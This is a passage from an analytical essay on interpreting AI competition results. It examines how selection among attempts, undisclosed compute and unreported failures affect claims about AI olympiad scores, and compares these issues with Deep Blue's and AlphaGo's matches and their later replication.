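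This resembles the five-pass checker in the table, but nobody knows its actual error rates. Huang and Yang observed that the grader seldom missed a serious error and sometimes flagged trivial gaps, but said they had no quantitative results. They also ran the whole procedure "some number of times" on each problem to get a correct solution, but didn't say how many. Their result therefore shows that the procedure can work, but it might succeed nearly every time or only once in fifty runs. Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that the result was neither preregistered nor independently verified.

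The first two versions of the paper had another weakness. The researchers had told the model to use induction on the first problem and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) on the second. Huang and Yang call these hints general, while Marcus, writing with Ernest Davis, called them problem-specific. Both descriptions are partly right. Induction is among the first methods a trained student would try on many problems, but somebody had to choose it for this one, and Evan Chen's reference solution also uses it.

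For the third version, Huang and Yang removed the hints without changing the code and again obtained solutions to both problems. This took more computation, but they do not state how much. The model therefore did not need the hints, though they had spared it an unknown number of failed attempts. For this reason, it can be hard to tell from a final score whether a model had a hint or made more attempts.

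The fourth version, from October 2025, reports solving the same five problems with Grok 4 and with GPT-5 in place of Gemini. All three models failed on the sixth, for which Gemini gave the obvious but incorrect answer of 4048.

A later test by MathArena is stronger evidence for the method. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which also requires full proofs. With the scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. Without it, the model scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. Neither hints nor unreported runs by Huang and Yang can explain the difference, because the code was public before the competition and MathArena ran the test.

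### ByteDance's late fifth proof

Selection is much easier with formal proofs, because Lean checks each one and a wrong proof practically never passes. The system can submit any proof that Lean accepts, so every additional try raises its chances. *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance, 2025) describes a system that takes full advantage of this.

In its lightest setting, the system makes 8 to 16 attempts at a proof and revises each up to 8 to 16 times in response to Lean's error messages. This takes one or two hours. In its heaviest setting, which takes days, the system proposes about 5,000 conjectures that might help solve the problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. It then uses several hundred of the most promising proved statements in the main proof.

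Revising a failed proof can be far more efficient than starting again. ByteDance's system solved a medium-difficulty problem from the 2022 olympiad in its lightest setting, which is equivalent to writing 64 to 256 complete proofs. Without revisions, it needed a budget of 8,192 proofs. The number of attempts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each attempt could build on the last.

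The IMO committee asked for the companies' proofs by 18 July 2025, two days after the students' second paper. ByteDance had proved four problems by then. A separate geometry program solved the second problem in two seconds once people had translated it. The fifth problem needed a medium search, and the third and fourth needed the heaviest search. ByteDance's system finished its proof of the first problem after the deadline.

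ByteDance's summary of the paper gives the result as five of the six problems solved, while the paper's results table gives four, with five "post-competition". Four is the contest result, which Riehl described as silver-medal level. Five full solutions by the deadline would have earned 35 points, the same as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The late proof is equally valid, so five is the right count of the problems the system could solve, but it should not appear beside scores that other entrants achieved by the deadline.

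### Whether internal search is fair

Riehl, who compared best-of-n to students pooling their work, adds that the human contestants' scores would probably improve too if the rules allowed pooling. The sixth problem, which Marcus says 6 of the 630 contestants solved completely, gives an idea of how much. A random group of six contestants would include at least one of those solvers about 6% of the time, and a group of 32 about 27% of the time. The group would still have to recognise the right solution.

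People usually reply, as they do to Tao's altered exam, that internal search is part of the system being tested, and that someone who wants a theorem proved has no reason to care about the drafts.

This reply works if the system makes the selection itself, by a rule its developers fixed beforehand. If a person reads the candidates and picks the best, that person's mathematical judgement contributes to the score. The reply also defends the whole system, but people often credit the model inside it. If the MathArena judge was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about 4 points on the 2025 problems without selection. It scored 13 with the knockout tournament, and in Huang and Yang's scaffold it produced proofs that would be worth 35. All three figures can be accurate, but only the lowest describes what a user would get by asking the model once.

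### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed

OpenAI's announcement did not mention parallel work, but Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the team had scaled up "parallel compute" and that the system had a "multi-agent component". He declined to give details, but his description means that both gold-medal entries used some form of parallel work.

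His colleague Sheryl Hsu said that they had used a lot of computing power on the sixth problem before the model answered that it did not have a solution. In terms of the table of checkers, the system rejected all its candidates instead of submitting the least bad one. This is a good sign for the quality of OpenAI's selection, though a single case cannot show how reliable that selection is.

Alexander Wei said in the same interview that the team read many samples during testing but hired outside medallists to grade the olympiad proofs. The graders were therefore not OpenAI employees, a detail missing from the announcement. Brown added that the team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs to make them more readable, but decided to publish the originals.

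Google DeepMind disclosed from the start that its model used parallel thinking. But neither company has published how many lines of reasoning its model pursued, how many candidate proofs it discarded, or whether anyone ran the whole system more than once on the same problem.

| Entry at the 2025 olympiad | Search inside one run | Runs of the whole system | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models tested by MathArena | 32 proofs for each answer | Four per problem | Average of the four |
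| Huang and Yang | Repeated drafts and corrections | "Some number", not stated | One accepted proof for each of five problems |
| ByteDance | Up to thousands of conjectures | Medium and heavy searches in parallel | Four proofs in time, a fifth later |
| OpenAI | Parallel, amount not disclosed | Not disclosed | One proof for each of five problems |
| Google DeepMind | Parallel, amount not disclosed | Not disclosed | One proof for each of five problems |

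A company could make repeated attempts within the 4.5-hour limit by running copies of its system side by side. There is no evidence that either company ran extra copies and let people choose among the results, and five complete proofs would be a strong result even if it had. But because of the gaps in the table, no one can calculate a success rate from the two gold medals.

### The results that nobody announces

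A company that fails in private has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose ten companies each test a model on an olympiad, each model has a 20% chance of gold, and only the companies that get gold publish their results. On average, two companies will announce gold, and a reader who counts only the announcements will see a 100% success rate instead of 20%.

A single company can produce the same effect by entering many contests. A model with a 50% chance of winning each contest is five times as likely to win a single contest as a model with a 10% chance, so one win in one contest is fairly good evidence that the company has the stronger model. But in ten contests, the stronger model wins at least once 99.9% of the time and the weaker one 65% of the time. If the company announces only that it has won a contest, that announcement is just 1.5 times as likely with the stronger model as with the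 weaker one.

IBM and DeepMind could not hide a defeat in their main matches, because they had announced the opponent, the dates and the number of games beforehand. Deep Blue's loss in 1996 was as public as its win in 1997. But DeepMind held AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui behind closed doors in October 2015 and announced the 5–0 result the following January, so the public might never have heard of the match if AlphaGo had lost.

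The IMO takes place only once a year, so unreported entrants and models are a greater concern for the 2025 olympiad than unreported contests. The IMO said that several companies had tested models privately, and a company could have tried multiple models and reported only the best. Unreported attempts would affect any claim about how often the leading AI systems of mid-2025 would have earned gold, but not the claim that two systems solved five problems.

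Unlike some developers, ByteDance published its failures as well as its successes. It reported a score below gold, and its paper also gives results on 155 problems from earlier olympiads, of which the system proved 121. It solved 47 of the 55 easy problems but only 27 of the 44 hard ones. These rates may be too high because the old problems could have been in the training data.

Epoch AI's analyst reported failures too. He gave the public version of Deep Think one hard problem from an earlier olympiad six times, and it failed every time. A small number of tries can also make a system look weaker than it is. A model with a 5% success rate would fail six times in a row 74% of the time, but it would usually solve the problem if it had 32 tries and a checker that always recognized a correct answer.

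Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first AI developers to publish their results from the 2026 olympiad, and both had perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, noted that others might follow in the coming days. Developers with perfect scores have the least reason to wait, so the first results published will tend to be the best ones.

In this case, though, selection probably explains little of the success. According to the same report, the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four other leading models and said that all four scored 42. The report does not include how many tries they had or who marked the proofs. But a large number of hidden failures is a less plausible explanation when six systems from six developers all reach the maximum than when only one or two do.

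### Registering entries in advance

Medical researchers register clinical trials before they collect data, so that a disappointing trial cannot disappear unnoticed. AI companies could do the same for contests. Before seeing the problems, a company would name the exact version of its model and state how many times it would run the system, how many candidate solutions each run could generate, how the system would choose among them and who would mark the result. It would also commit to publishing the score, whatever it was.

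For the 2025 olympiad, such a statement could have been a single paragraph published on 14 July, the day before the first exam paper. It would have ruled out withdrawing quietly, choosing among several models after the marking, and using hints that someone wrote after reading the problems. Huang and Yang would have had to give a figure instead of writing "some number of times".

Registration has limits. A company could still rehearse as much as it liked on old problems, though this is no more objectionable than a student practicing. A dishonest company could make extra runs in secret, so an observer or a complete record of the run would still be necessary. A run could also include an enormous number of candidate solutions, but readers would know that it did.

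The 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) put part of this into practice. It required companies to register before the contest and allowed each organisation at most three models, each with its own identifier. Each model beyond the free places cost 25,000 euros. A company therefore could not enter twenty variants and present the luckiest as its only attempt.

Organisations could still select among attempts within those limits, since three models with 50 submissions each allowed up to 150 submissions per problem. The organisers also planned to publish percentiles instead of the scores of individual models, so readers would not learn how much of the exam any entry had solved.

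## How much computing power the winners used

A company can use more computing power in a contest by running a model many times on one problem, using more processors, searching more deeply, or training its system for longer beforehand. The extra power can greatly improve results. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, rated the same version of AlphaGo on different machines. By those ratings, AlphaGo would have won about 1.5% of its games against Fan Hui, the European champion, with a single graphics chip, and 79% with the cluster used in their match.

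A win therefore shows what a program can do with a particular amount of computing power. Any estimate of AlphaGo's strength in October 2015 must specify the hardware it ran on.

### Training, answering and the clock

DeepMind used 50 graphics chips (GPUs) to train the networks for the version of AlphaGo that played Fan. The three training stages took about three weeks, one day and one week, or about 1,450 GPU-days in total, not counting the computing for the 30 million practice games that supplied positions for the last stage. A three-hour game on the match cluster of 176 GPUs took 22 GPU-days. Training used far more computing than any single game, but DeepMind had to do it only once.

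Training can replace much of the computation needed during a game. AlphaGo judged who was winning by running a trained network once on the position. This was nearly as accurate as playing the position out to the end many times with a strong network choosing the moves, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

A better network can also be too slow to use. DeepMind tested a larger one that averaged its predictions over eight rotated and reflected views of the board. It predicted expert moves slightly better than the match network, with 57.0% accuracy against 55.4%, and won 69% of games when the two played without search. But it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. When AlphaGo searched with the larger network, it won only 5% of its games against the version with the faster one.

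Training time is a poor guide to how much computing a program used. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games, overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol, although DeepMind had trained the older program for several months. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) also reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is more than 12 years of play, so around 1,500 games must have been running at once, on average.

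The olympiad's limit of 4.5 hours has the same weakness. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second and price of $10 per million tokens, one copy of a model can write 1.6 million tokens in a session for $16. A thousand copies running in parallel can try a thousand approaches in the same time, writing 1.6 billion tokens for $16,000. The limit does restrict the length of a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, because extra processors cannot speed up such a chain.

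### Deep Blue's 480 chess chips

Deep Blue's computing power is well documented. The paper by its developers Murray Campbell, Joe Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu describes a supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips built only for chess, for a total of 480 chips. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so in theory they could have searched about a billion per second together. But it is hard to keep hundreds of chips usefully busy on one position, and the machine averaged 126 million per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. IBM's well-known figure of 200 million is typical only of quiet positions. At 126 million per second, a three-minute search covered about 23 billion positions.

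The machine that lost to Kasparov in 1996 had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. For the 1997 rematch, which it won, IBM added hardware and redesigned the chips to recognise more than 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. Joel Benjamin also spent months looking for weaknesses. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes because IBM never entered the 1997 program in a match on the 1996 hardware.

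Positions per second cannot be used to compare computing power across the contests either. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, but running a neural network on one position takes several orders of magnitude more computation than applying a traditional formula.

### What 25 times the hardware bought

The 2016 paper on AlphaGo gives ratings for a range of machines, on a scale where Fan is rated 2,908. The last column of the table converts each rating into an expected score against Fan. Crazy Stone was one of the strongest commercial Go programs of the time.

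| Program | Hardware | Elo rating | Expected score against Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 ordinary processors (CPUs) | 1,929 | 0.4% |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 1.5% |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 27% |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 47% |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 79% |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 | 82% |

The match cluster had 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine with eight GPUs, and AlphaGo's rating was 250 points higher on it, a little over 50 points for each doubling. The cluster won 77% of its games against the single machine, with a margin of error from 70% to 82%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 210 points. DeepMind then tried a cluster 60% larger and gained only 28 points. The larger cluster won 53% of its games against the match cluster, with a margin of error from 39% to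 67%, so even that small gain is unconfirmed.

At the low end, going from one GPU to two raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 Elo points. With only one GPU, the search probably spent most of its time waiting for the networks.

A hardware list also shows only the maximum amount of computing a program could have done. On the same 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, AlphaGo was rated 2,203 when it ran one search thread and 2,890 when it ran 40 in parallel.

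The ratings come from fast games between programs, with the thinking time given in the paper as five seconds per move in one place and two in another. Fan had an hour for each of his formal games, so the expected scores against him are rough. He also played five informal games at a faster pace and won two. AlphaGo may have gained more from the extra time than he did, but chance could easily explain the difference between 5–0 in the formal games and 3–2 in the informal ones.

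### The chips that beat Lee Sedol

Sources give conflicting figures for the match in Seoul. After the first game, Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, citing DeepMind's January paper. Those numbers are correct for the match against Fan five months earlier. The other figures, 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, come from the same paper and describe the largest version DeepMind had tested.

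DeepMind had switched to another kind of chip for the Seoul match. In May 2016, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) announced the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google had designed for machine learning. TOP500 (2016) reported Jouppi's statement that these chips had powered AlphaGo against Lee. The following year, the AlphaGo Zero paper, written by the team that built the program, put the number at 48 TPUs, spread over many machines.

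A TPU ran neural networks much faster than a GPU. Jouppi compared the improvement to three generations of Moore's law, the trend by which chips roughly double in capacity every couple of years. Three doublings make a factor of eight, so the 48 TPUs may have matched several hundred GPUs, more than the 176 used earlier. The conversion is very rough, because Jouppi was comparing performance for a given amount of electricity.

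The new chips alone probably don't explain why AlphaGo gained almost 600 points between the two matches, since the last GPUs added in 2015 had helped so little. DeepMind had also enlarged and retrained the networks. But the effects of the hardware and the better networks can't be fully separated, because larger networks take longer to run and faster chips made them practical during a game.

### Brundage's adjustment for hardware

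Between the announcement of Fan's defeat and the match in Seoul, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that people should judge AlphaGo's advance only after adjusting for hardware. He thought small teams with little computing power had one state of the art and large teams with a lot of it had another, and that comparing AlphaGo on a cluster with Crazy Stone on one machine confused the two. He suggested running Crazy Stone on a cluster as well. He also wanted to adjust for training data and for effort, since 15 to 20 people had worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on a rival program at Facebook.

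Brundage still called the result impressive and concluded only that people should be somewhat less surprised by it. The same figures also suggested to him that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, since hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. With the computers of 10 or 20 years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one step.

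DeepMind's ratings allow a partial test of his argument. On the match cluster, AlphaGo was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. On one machine with eight GPUs, its lead was 961 points, or 79% of the original, and with one GPU it was 252 points, or 21%. Even the one-GPU comparison is not quite equal, because Crazy Stone had fewer CPUs and no GPU. After adjusting for hardware, most of the advance or only a small part of it remains, depending on which machine one considers normal.

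The gain from GPUs probably should not be credited to hardware alone, either. Without its neural networks, AlphaGo on 48 CPUs was rated only 1,457, well below Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs. The network that proposed moves, playing without any search, was rated 1,517 and beat Crazy Stone in 8% of their games. (Brundage wrote that AlphaGo had outperformed all earlier programs without its tree search, but the version that did so still used tree search and left out only the rapid simulated games that AlphaGo used as a second way to judge a position.) AlphaGo needed both the networks and the chips to run them quickly. A method that can turn more hardware into better play is an advance, and subtracting everything the GPUs added removes part of that advance too.

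Adjusting for hardware can also make a result more impressive. Under the time limits used in Seoul, AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs and won 100 games to 0 against the 48-TPU program that had defeated Lee. It had a twelfth of the chips, so extra hardware during the games cannot explain the result. After longer training, its network reached a rating of 3,055 without any search, only 89 points below the program that used 176 GPUs to beat Fan.

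Adjusting for training compute would be less favorable to the winners. OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew roughly tenfold a year in the years leading up to AlphaGo Zero, mainly because researchers used more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. But the computation needed to reach a given level of play also fell quickly. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, needed only an eighth of the computation to match AlphaGo Zero a year later.

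### What is known about the olympiad models

Nobody outside the two companies can make a table like AlphaGo's for the 2025 olympiad. Both companies said their models worked in parallel, but neither has published the number or type of processors, the amount of text its model generated, the cost of the run, or the computation used to train the model.

| Entry | Hardware during the contest | Work done | Training |
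|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 30 processors, 480 chess chips | 126 million positions per second in longer searches | Comparatively little, since people wrote most of the evaluation |
| AlphaGo against Fan, 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | Thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue | 50 GPUs for about four weeks, plus practice games |
| AlphaGo against Lee, 2016 | 48 TPUs | Not published | Several months, hardware not published |
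| OpenAI, 2025 | Not published | Hours of parallel work, amount not published | Not published |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not published | Hours of parallel work, amount not published | Not published |

In August 2025, Google released a faster variation of its gold-medal model to subscribers. In Google's tests, this version reached bronze level on the same olympiad, which required 19 points, compared with 35 for gold. The drop suggests that the gold depended heavily on using more computation. But Google did not state how much less computation the faster version used, or how else the two models differed.

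Huang and Yang used a public model to produce proofs for the same five problems, which suggests that the problems did not require a huge amount of computing power, although the number of runs is unknown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have used far more than they needed.

### How fast an expensive result becomes cheap

Terence Tao refuses to comment on results whose method wasn't disclosed in advance, which suggests a strict rule that a result can't be interpreted if its computing budget is unknown. The 35 points could have come from a model that proves olympiad problems easily or from one that needs a data centre for each problem. Epoch AI's analyst was less strict about AlphaProof's three-day proofs in 2024, reasoning that engineers can usually speed up a system once it works. On that view, an unknown budget limits only what people can say about cost and efficiency.

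Recent prices give the relaxed view considerable support. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report behind the article, measures this trend from 2023. In one example, answering a question from a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

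The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a system first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the average rate, a run that cost $100,000 in July 2025 would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls of 24.5-fold on one set of competition problems, MATH 500, and only 3.23-fold on a harder one, AIME 2024. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that market prices adjusted for model quality fell by about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token.

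These findings can both be true because Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu measured prices across the whole market. The cheapest model is the better guide to the cost of repeating the 2025 result. Zhu's figures suggest that the next record may not be cheap when a company first sets it. A lower price also doesn't necessarily mean less computation. Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies operate at large losses with investors' backing, so part of the price drop may be a subsidy.

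When prices fall this fast, not knowing what a run cost makes it harder to predict when others could afford to repeat it. Suppose outsiders cannot tell whether a run cost $1,000 or $100,000. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the date when the same result will reach a given price is uncertain by about 1.8 years. At the slower AIME rate, the uncertainty is almost four years. That matters a great deal to someone planning a business or a regulation, but the proofs can still be interpreted without knowing the cost.

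### Claims that depend on the budget

The claim that AI models proved five of the six olympiad problems does not depend on how much computing power they used. No realistic amount of computing power would let a program find such proofs by producing text at random, so correct proofs are evidence of mathematical ability however much the models used. Similarly, if IBM had needed ten times as many chips, Deep Blue's win would still show that a machine could beat Kasparov in a match.

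An estimate of a system's strength has to include how much computing power it used, because that is part of what defines the system. Comparisons between systems need this figure too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points, but if one had used a hundred times as much computation as the other, it would have been far less efficient despite the equal score.

Claims about the rate of progress need figures for the computing power used at both dates. Google DeepMind went from 28 points in 2024, with some problems taking days, to 35 points in 2025, within 4.5 hours per session. Part of that improvement could have come from running more processors in parallel. Without computing figures for either year, nobody can tell how much came from better methods.

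An order-of-magnitude estimate would be enough for most of these purposes. A company could say whether each problem cost closer to $10 or $10,000 without revealing its hardware. DeepMind published far more than that about AlphaGo within four months of the program's win over Fan Hui.

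## Whether later contests confirmed the wins, and where the winners still failed

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the 2025 olympiad models each achieved their famous result once. Replication means getting a result again with new games or problems, preferably in tests run by other people. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when it faces unusual inputs or an opponent looking for weaknesses.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents, but one opponent in a thousand knows a trick that nearly always beats it. The trick lowers the program's win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a long series of new games would confirm its strength but probably not reveal the flaw. Conversely, a mediocre program may have no special weakness and still never repeat a lucky match win.

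Testing a particular machine again requires new games with that machine, because games with a different one test only the broader claim that computers can do the task.

### Chess from 1997 to 2006

IBM refused a rematch, and Deep Blue never competed again, as the Chessprogramming wiki notes. So only other programs could confirm that a computer was able to beat the best human player in a match, and the first three to try drew their matches.

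| Date | Program | Opponent | Program's score | Chance that an equal player would do at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 60% |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3–3 | 61% |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Garry Kasparov | 2–2 | 64% |
| June 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5–0.5 | 0.3% |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 | 19% |

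(The last column assumes, as before, that half of all games between equals are draws.)

The terms of the 2002 match in Bahrain addressed several of Kasparov's complaints about New York. Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov two years earlier, received a copy of the program months in advance, and its makers could not change it afterwards. He led 3–1 after four games but lost the next two, one of them by blundering a piece.

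Across the three drawn matches, each side scored 9 points out of 18, which puts the programs within about 110 rating points of their opponents. Six years after Deep Blue's win, the best evidence was that leading programs and leading humans were about equally strong. The newer programs ran on far smaller computers than Deep Blue, so these draws don't show that its win was lucky.

Hydra, which ran on a cluster with specialised chips, won five games and drew one against Adams, then seventh in the world. That score converts into a lead of about 417 rating points, or about 80 at the low end of the margin of error. Kasparov's official rating was about 75 points above Adams's at the time, so even the low estimate makes Hydra roughly Kasparov's equal. Around the same time, Hydra lost two games and drew one against the German correspondence player Arno Nickel, who had days for each move and could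 consult other chess programs.

Programs also won two team events against grandmasters in Bilbao, 8.5–3.5 in October 2004 and 8–4 in November 2005. In the second event Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz, which was probably the last time a human won a serious game against a top program at normal speed and on equal terms.

Kramnik, again the world champion, lost to Deep Fritz in Bonn in 2006. He had again received the program beforehand, and the rules let him see its stored opening moves during play. The match is best known for the second game, in which he overlooked a checkmate in one move in a position heading for a draw. Had he drawn that game, the match might have ended 3.5–2.5, the same score as in New York. On its own, the Bonn result is no stronger evidence than AlphaGo's 4–1 win, since an equal player would do as well 19% of the time.

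The case for the machines rests on their combined match results. From Bilbao in 2004 to Bonn in 2006, programs scored 26 points out of 36 against elite grandmasters. An equal player would do that well less than one time in 5,000. Starting in 2004 favors the programs because it leaves out the earlier drawn matches. With those included, the programs scored 35 points out of 54, and an equal player would still do as well only about one time in 700. These totals mix different programs and opponents, so they measure the general level of chess computers, not the strength of any one program.

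The end of 2005 is therefore a reasonable date for when computers surpassed elite grandmasters, and a computer beat the reigning champion a year later. Many people had concluded in May 1997 that computers were already better, about eight years before the evidence supported it.

Later programs also won without enormous hardware. Deep Fritz evaluated about eight million positions per second in Bonn, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average in its longer searches. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while searching fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

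Chess programs still had weaknesses that their results did not reveal. In the third game against X3D Fritz, Kasparov locked the pawns together so neither side could easily open the position. The program moved its pieces back and forth without a plan while he built an attack and won. In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura did something similar to Rybka, then the strongest program, in a three-minute online game. Rybka was ahead in material, but the position was completely blocked, and a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. To avoid the draw, Rybka gave up material and lost. Nobody concluded that Nakamura was the stronger player, but he had found a kind of position that Rybka played badly.

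### AlphaGo after Seoul

DeepMind tested later versions of AlphaGo much more widely. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an anonymous player, mostly under the name Master, won 60 games in a row on two Go servers against many of the world's best professionals. DeepMind then announced that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

Sixty wins in 60 games imply a true win rate of at least 95%, a lead of at least 515 rating points. But this estimate applies to fast games. Most of the players had well under a minute per move, which favors a computer because people lose more accuracy than programs do when they hurry. Some early opponents also did not know what they were playing against.

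The match with Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 addressed both problems. Ke, the top-ranked player in the world, had three hours per game. He knew his opponent and could study the 60 published games, far more than the five available to Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won 3–0. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but it was not designed to win by large margins, so the score doesn't show how close Ke came to winning. Three wins alone prove little, since an equal player would win all three one time in eight, but they make it hard to blame the 60 losses on time pressure.

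The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 has no published results against a human beyond those five games. It later lost 100 straight games to AlphaGo Zero, which puts the newer program's true win rate against it at 97% or more. AlphaGo Zero also beat Master, another version of AlphaGo, 89–11. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after its matches in Wuzhen, so AlphaGo Zero never played a public match against a person.

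Other teams soon repeated the result with their own programs. Researchers at Facebook built ELF OpenGo from DeepMind's published descriptions and released it for anyone to use. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian et al., 2019) reported 20 wins in 20 games against leading professionals, which puts the win rate at 86% or more. This is a full replication, with new games, new people and a program that outsiders could inspect.

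Lee Sedol played his last official games in December 2019, three years after the Seoul match, against HanDol, a South Korean program. To make the match interesting, he started the first game with a two-stone advantage, a handicap normally meant for the weaker player. He won that game after HanDol misjudged a fight, then lost the second on even terms and the third with two stones.

### The olympiad of July 2026

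The 2026 IMO in Shanghai gave AI developers six new problems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), a Chinese technology report, attributes Xiaohongshu's score to a self-correction mechanism. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. Three of them were Chinese, according to the same report, and two were American, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

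Xiaohongshu told the news agency AFP that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their proofs within a set time. It said the rules prohibited human intervention and the IMO's organisers marked the submissions. This arrangement was clearer than the one in 2025, when graders reported being asked to mark proofs at the closing party. But the account comes from a contestant and doesn't cover whether anyone watched the systems at work. Because Olympiad solutions tend to appear on internet forums within hours of an exam, the time limit and any ban on internet access matter more when companies start later than the students.

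The Xiaohongshu model is surprisingly small. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, called it the lightest of a family of three. According to *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, the company released the weights of a model from the same series in August. The article gives the model's size as 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which it uses 16 billion at a time. Outsiders can now test this model, which is closely related to the winning entry but may not be the same one.

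The chipmaker NVIDIA published the fullest account of a 2026 entry. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that official IMO graders gave their system 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on the third and sixth. Gold in 2025 took five complete solutions, one more than NVIDIA's system needed in 2026.

The system is an elaborate form of best-of-n. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system revised the most promising ones, producing up to 192 new proofs in each of at most seven further rounds. It chose among the surviving candidates using a final panel of 48 judgments.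 The system used no human help, formal proof checker or internet search.

NVIDIA also disclosed how much computation it used, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not done in 2025. The run generated 2.31 billion tokens and used about 4,785 GPU-hours, which would cost about $24,000 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the two that earned one point each were ready within 100 minutes. The rest of the 4.5 hours did not raise the score. NVIDIA released the trained models, the code and the submitted proofs, so other people can run the same system on new problems.

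### Repeated runs of public models

Outsiders can run a public model several times, which no contest does. None of the public models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the 2025 problems reached 40%. The results from 2026 are much better, but they differ in who marked the proofs and how many attempts went into each score.

| System | Score | Attempts behind the score | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
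| NVIDIA's entry | 30 | 384 first drafts per problem, then revisions | IMO graders |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Four solutions per problem, all counted | Three AI models, with human experts marking one solution in four |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, run by Cline | 42 | Best of several attempts at each problem | Two AI models, with a third settling disagreements |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, run by Cline | 30 | Best of several attempts at each problem | The same AI models |
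| GLM 5.2 with the AutoFyn scaffold | 32 | Repeated work inside the scaffold | An AI model, with three past medallists reviewing its audits |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closest to measuring a success rate. The model wrote four separate solutions to each of the six problems, without tools or a scaffold, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then marked the first solution in each packet and gave every one 7 out of 7. Anthropic had specified in advance which solutions they would mark, so it could not show them only the best ones.

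Twenty-four successes in 24 attempts would put the reliability at 88% or more, but the six that people marked support a minimum of only 61%. Both figures treat the attempts as independent, although the 24 cover just six problems. Two of the three AI judges were also Anthropic's own models. One solution exceeded the length limit, and Anthropic had the model write it again with less thinking, a small departure from one attempt each that the company reported.

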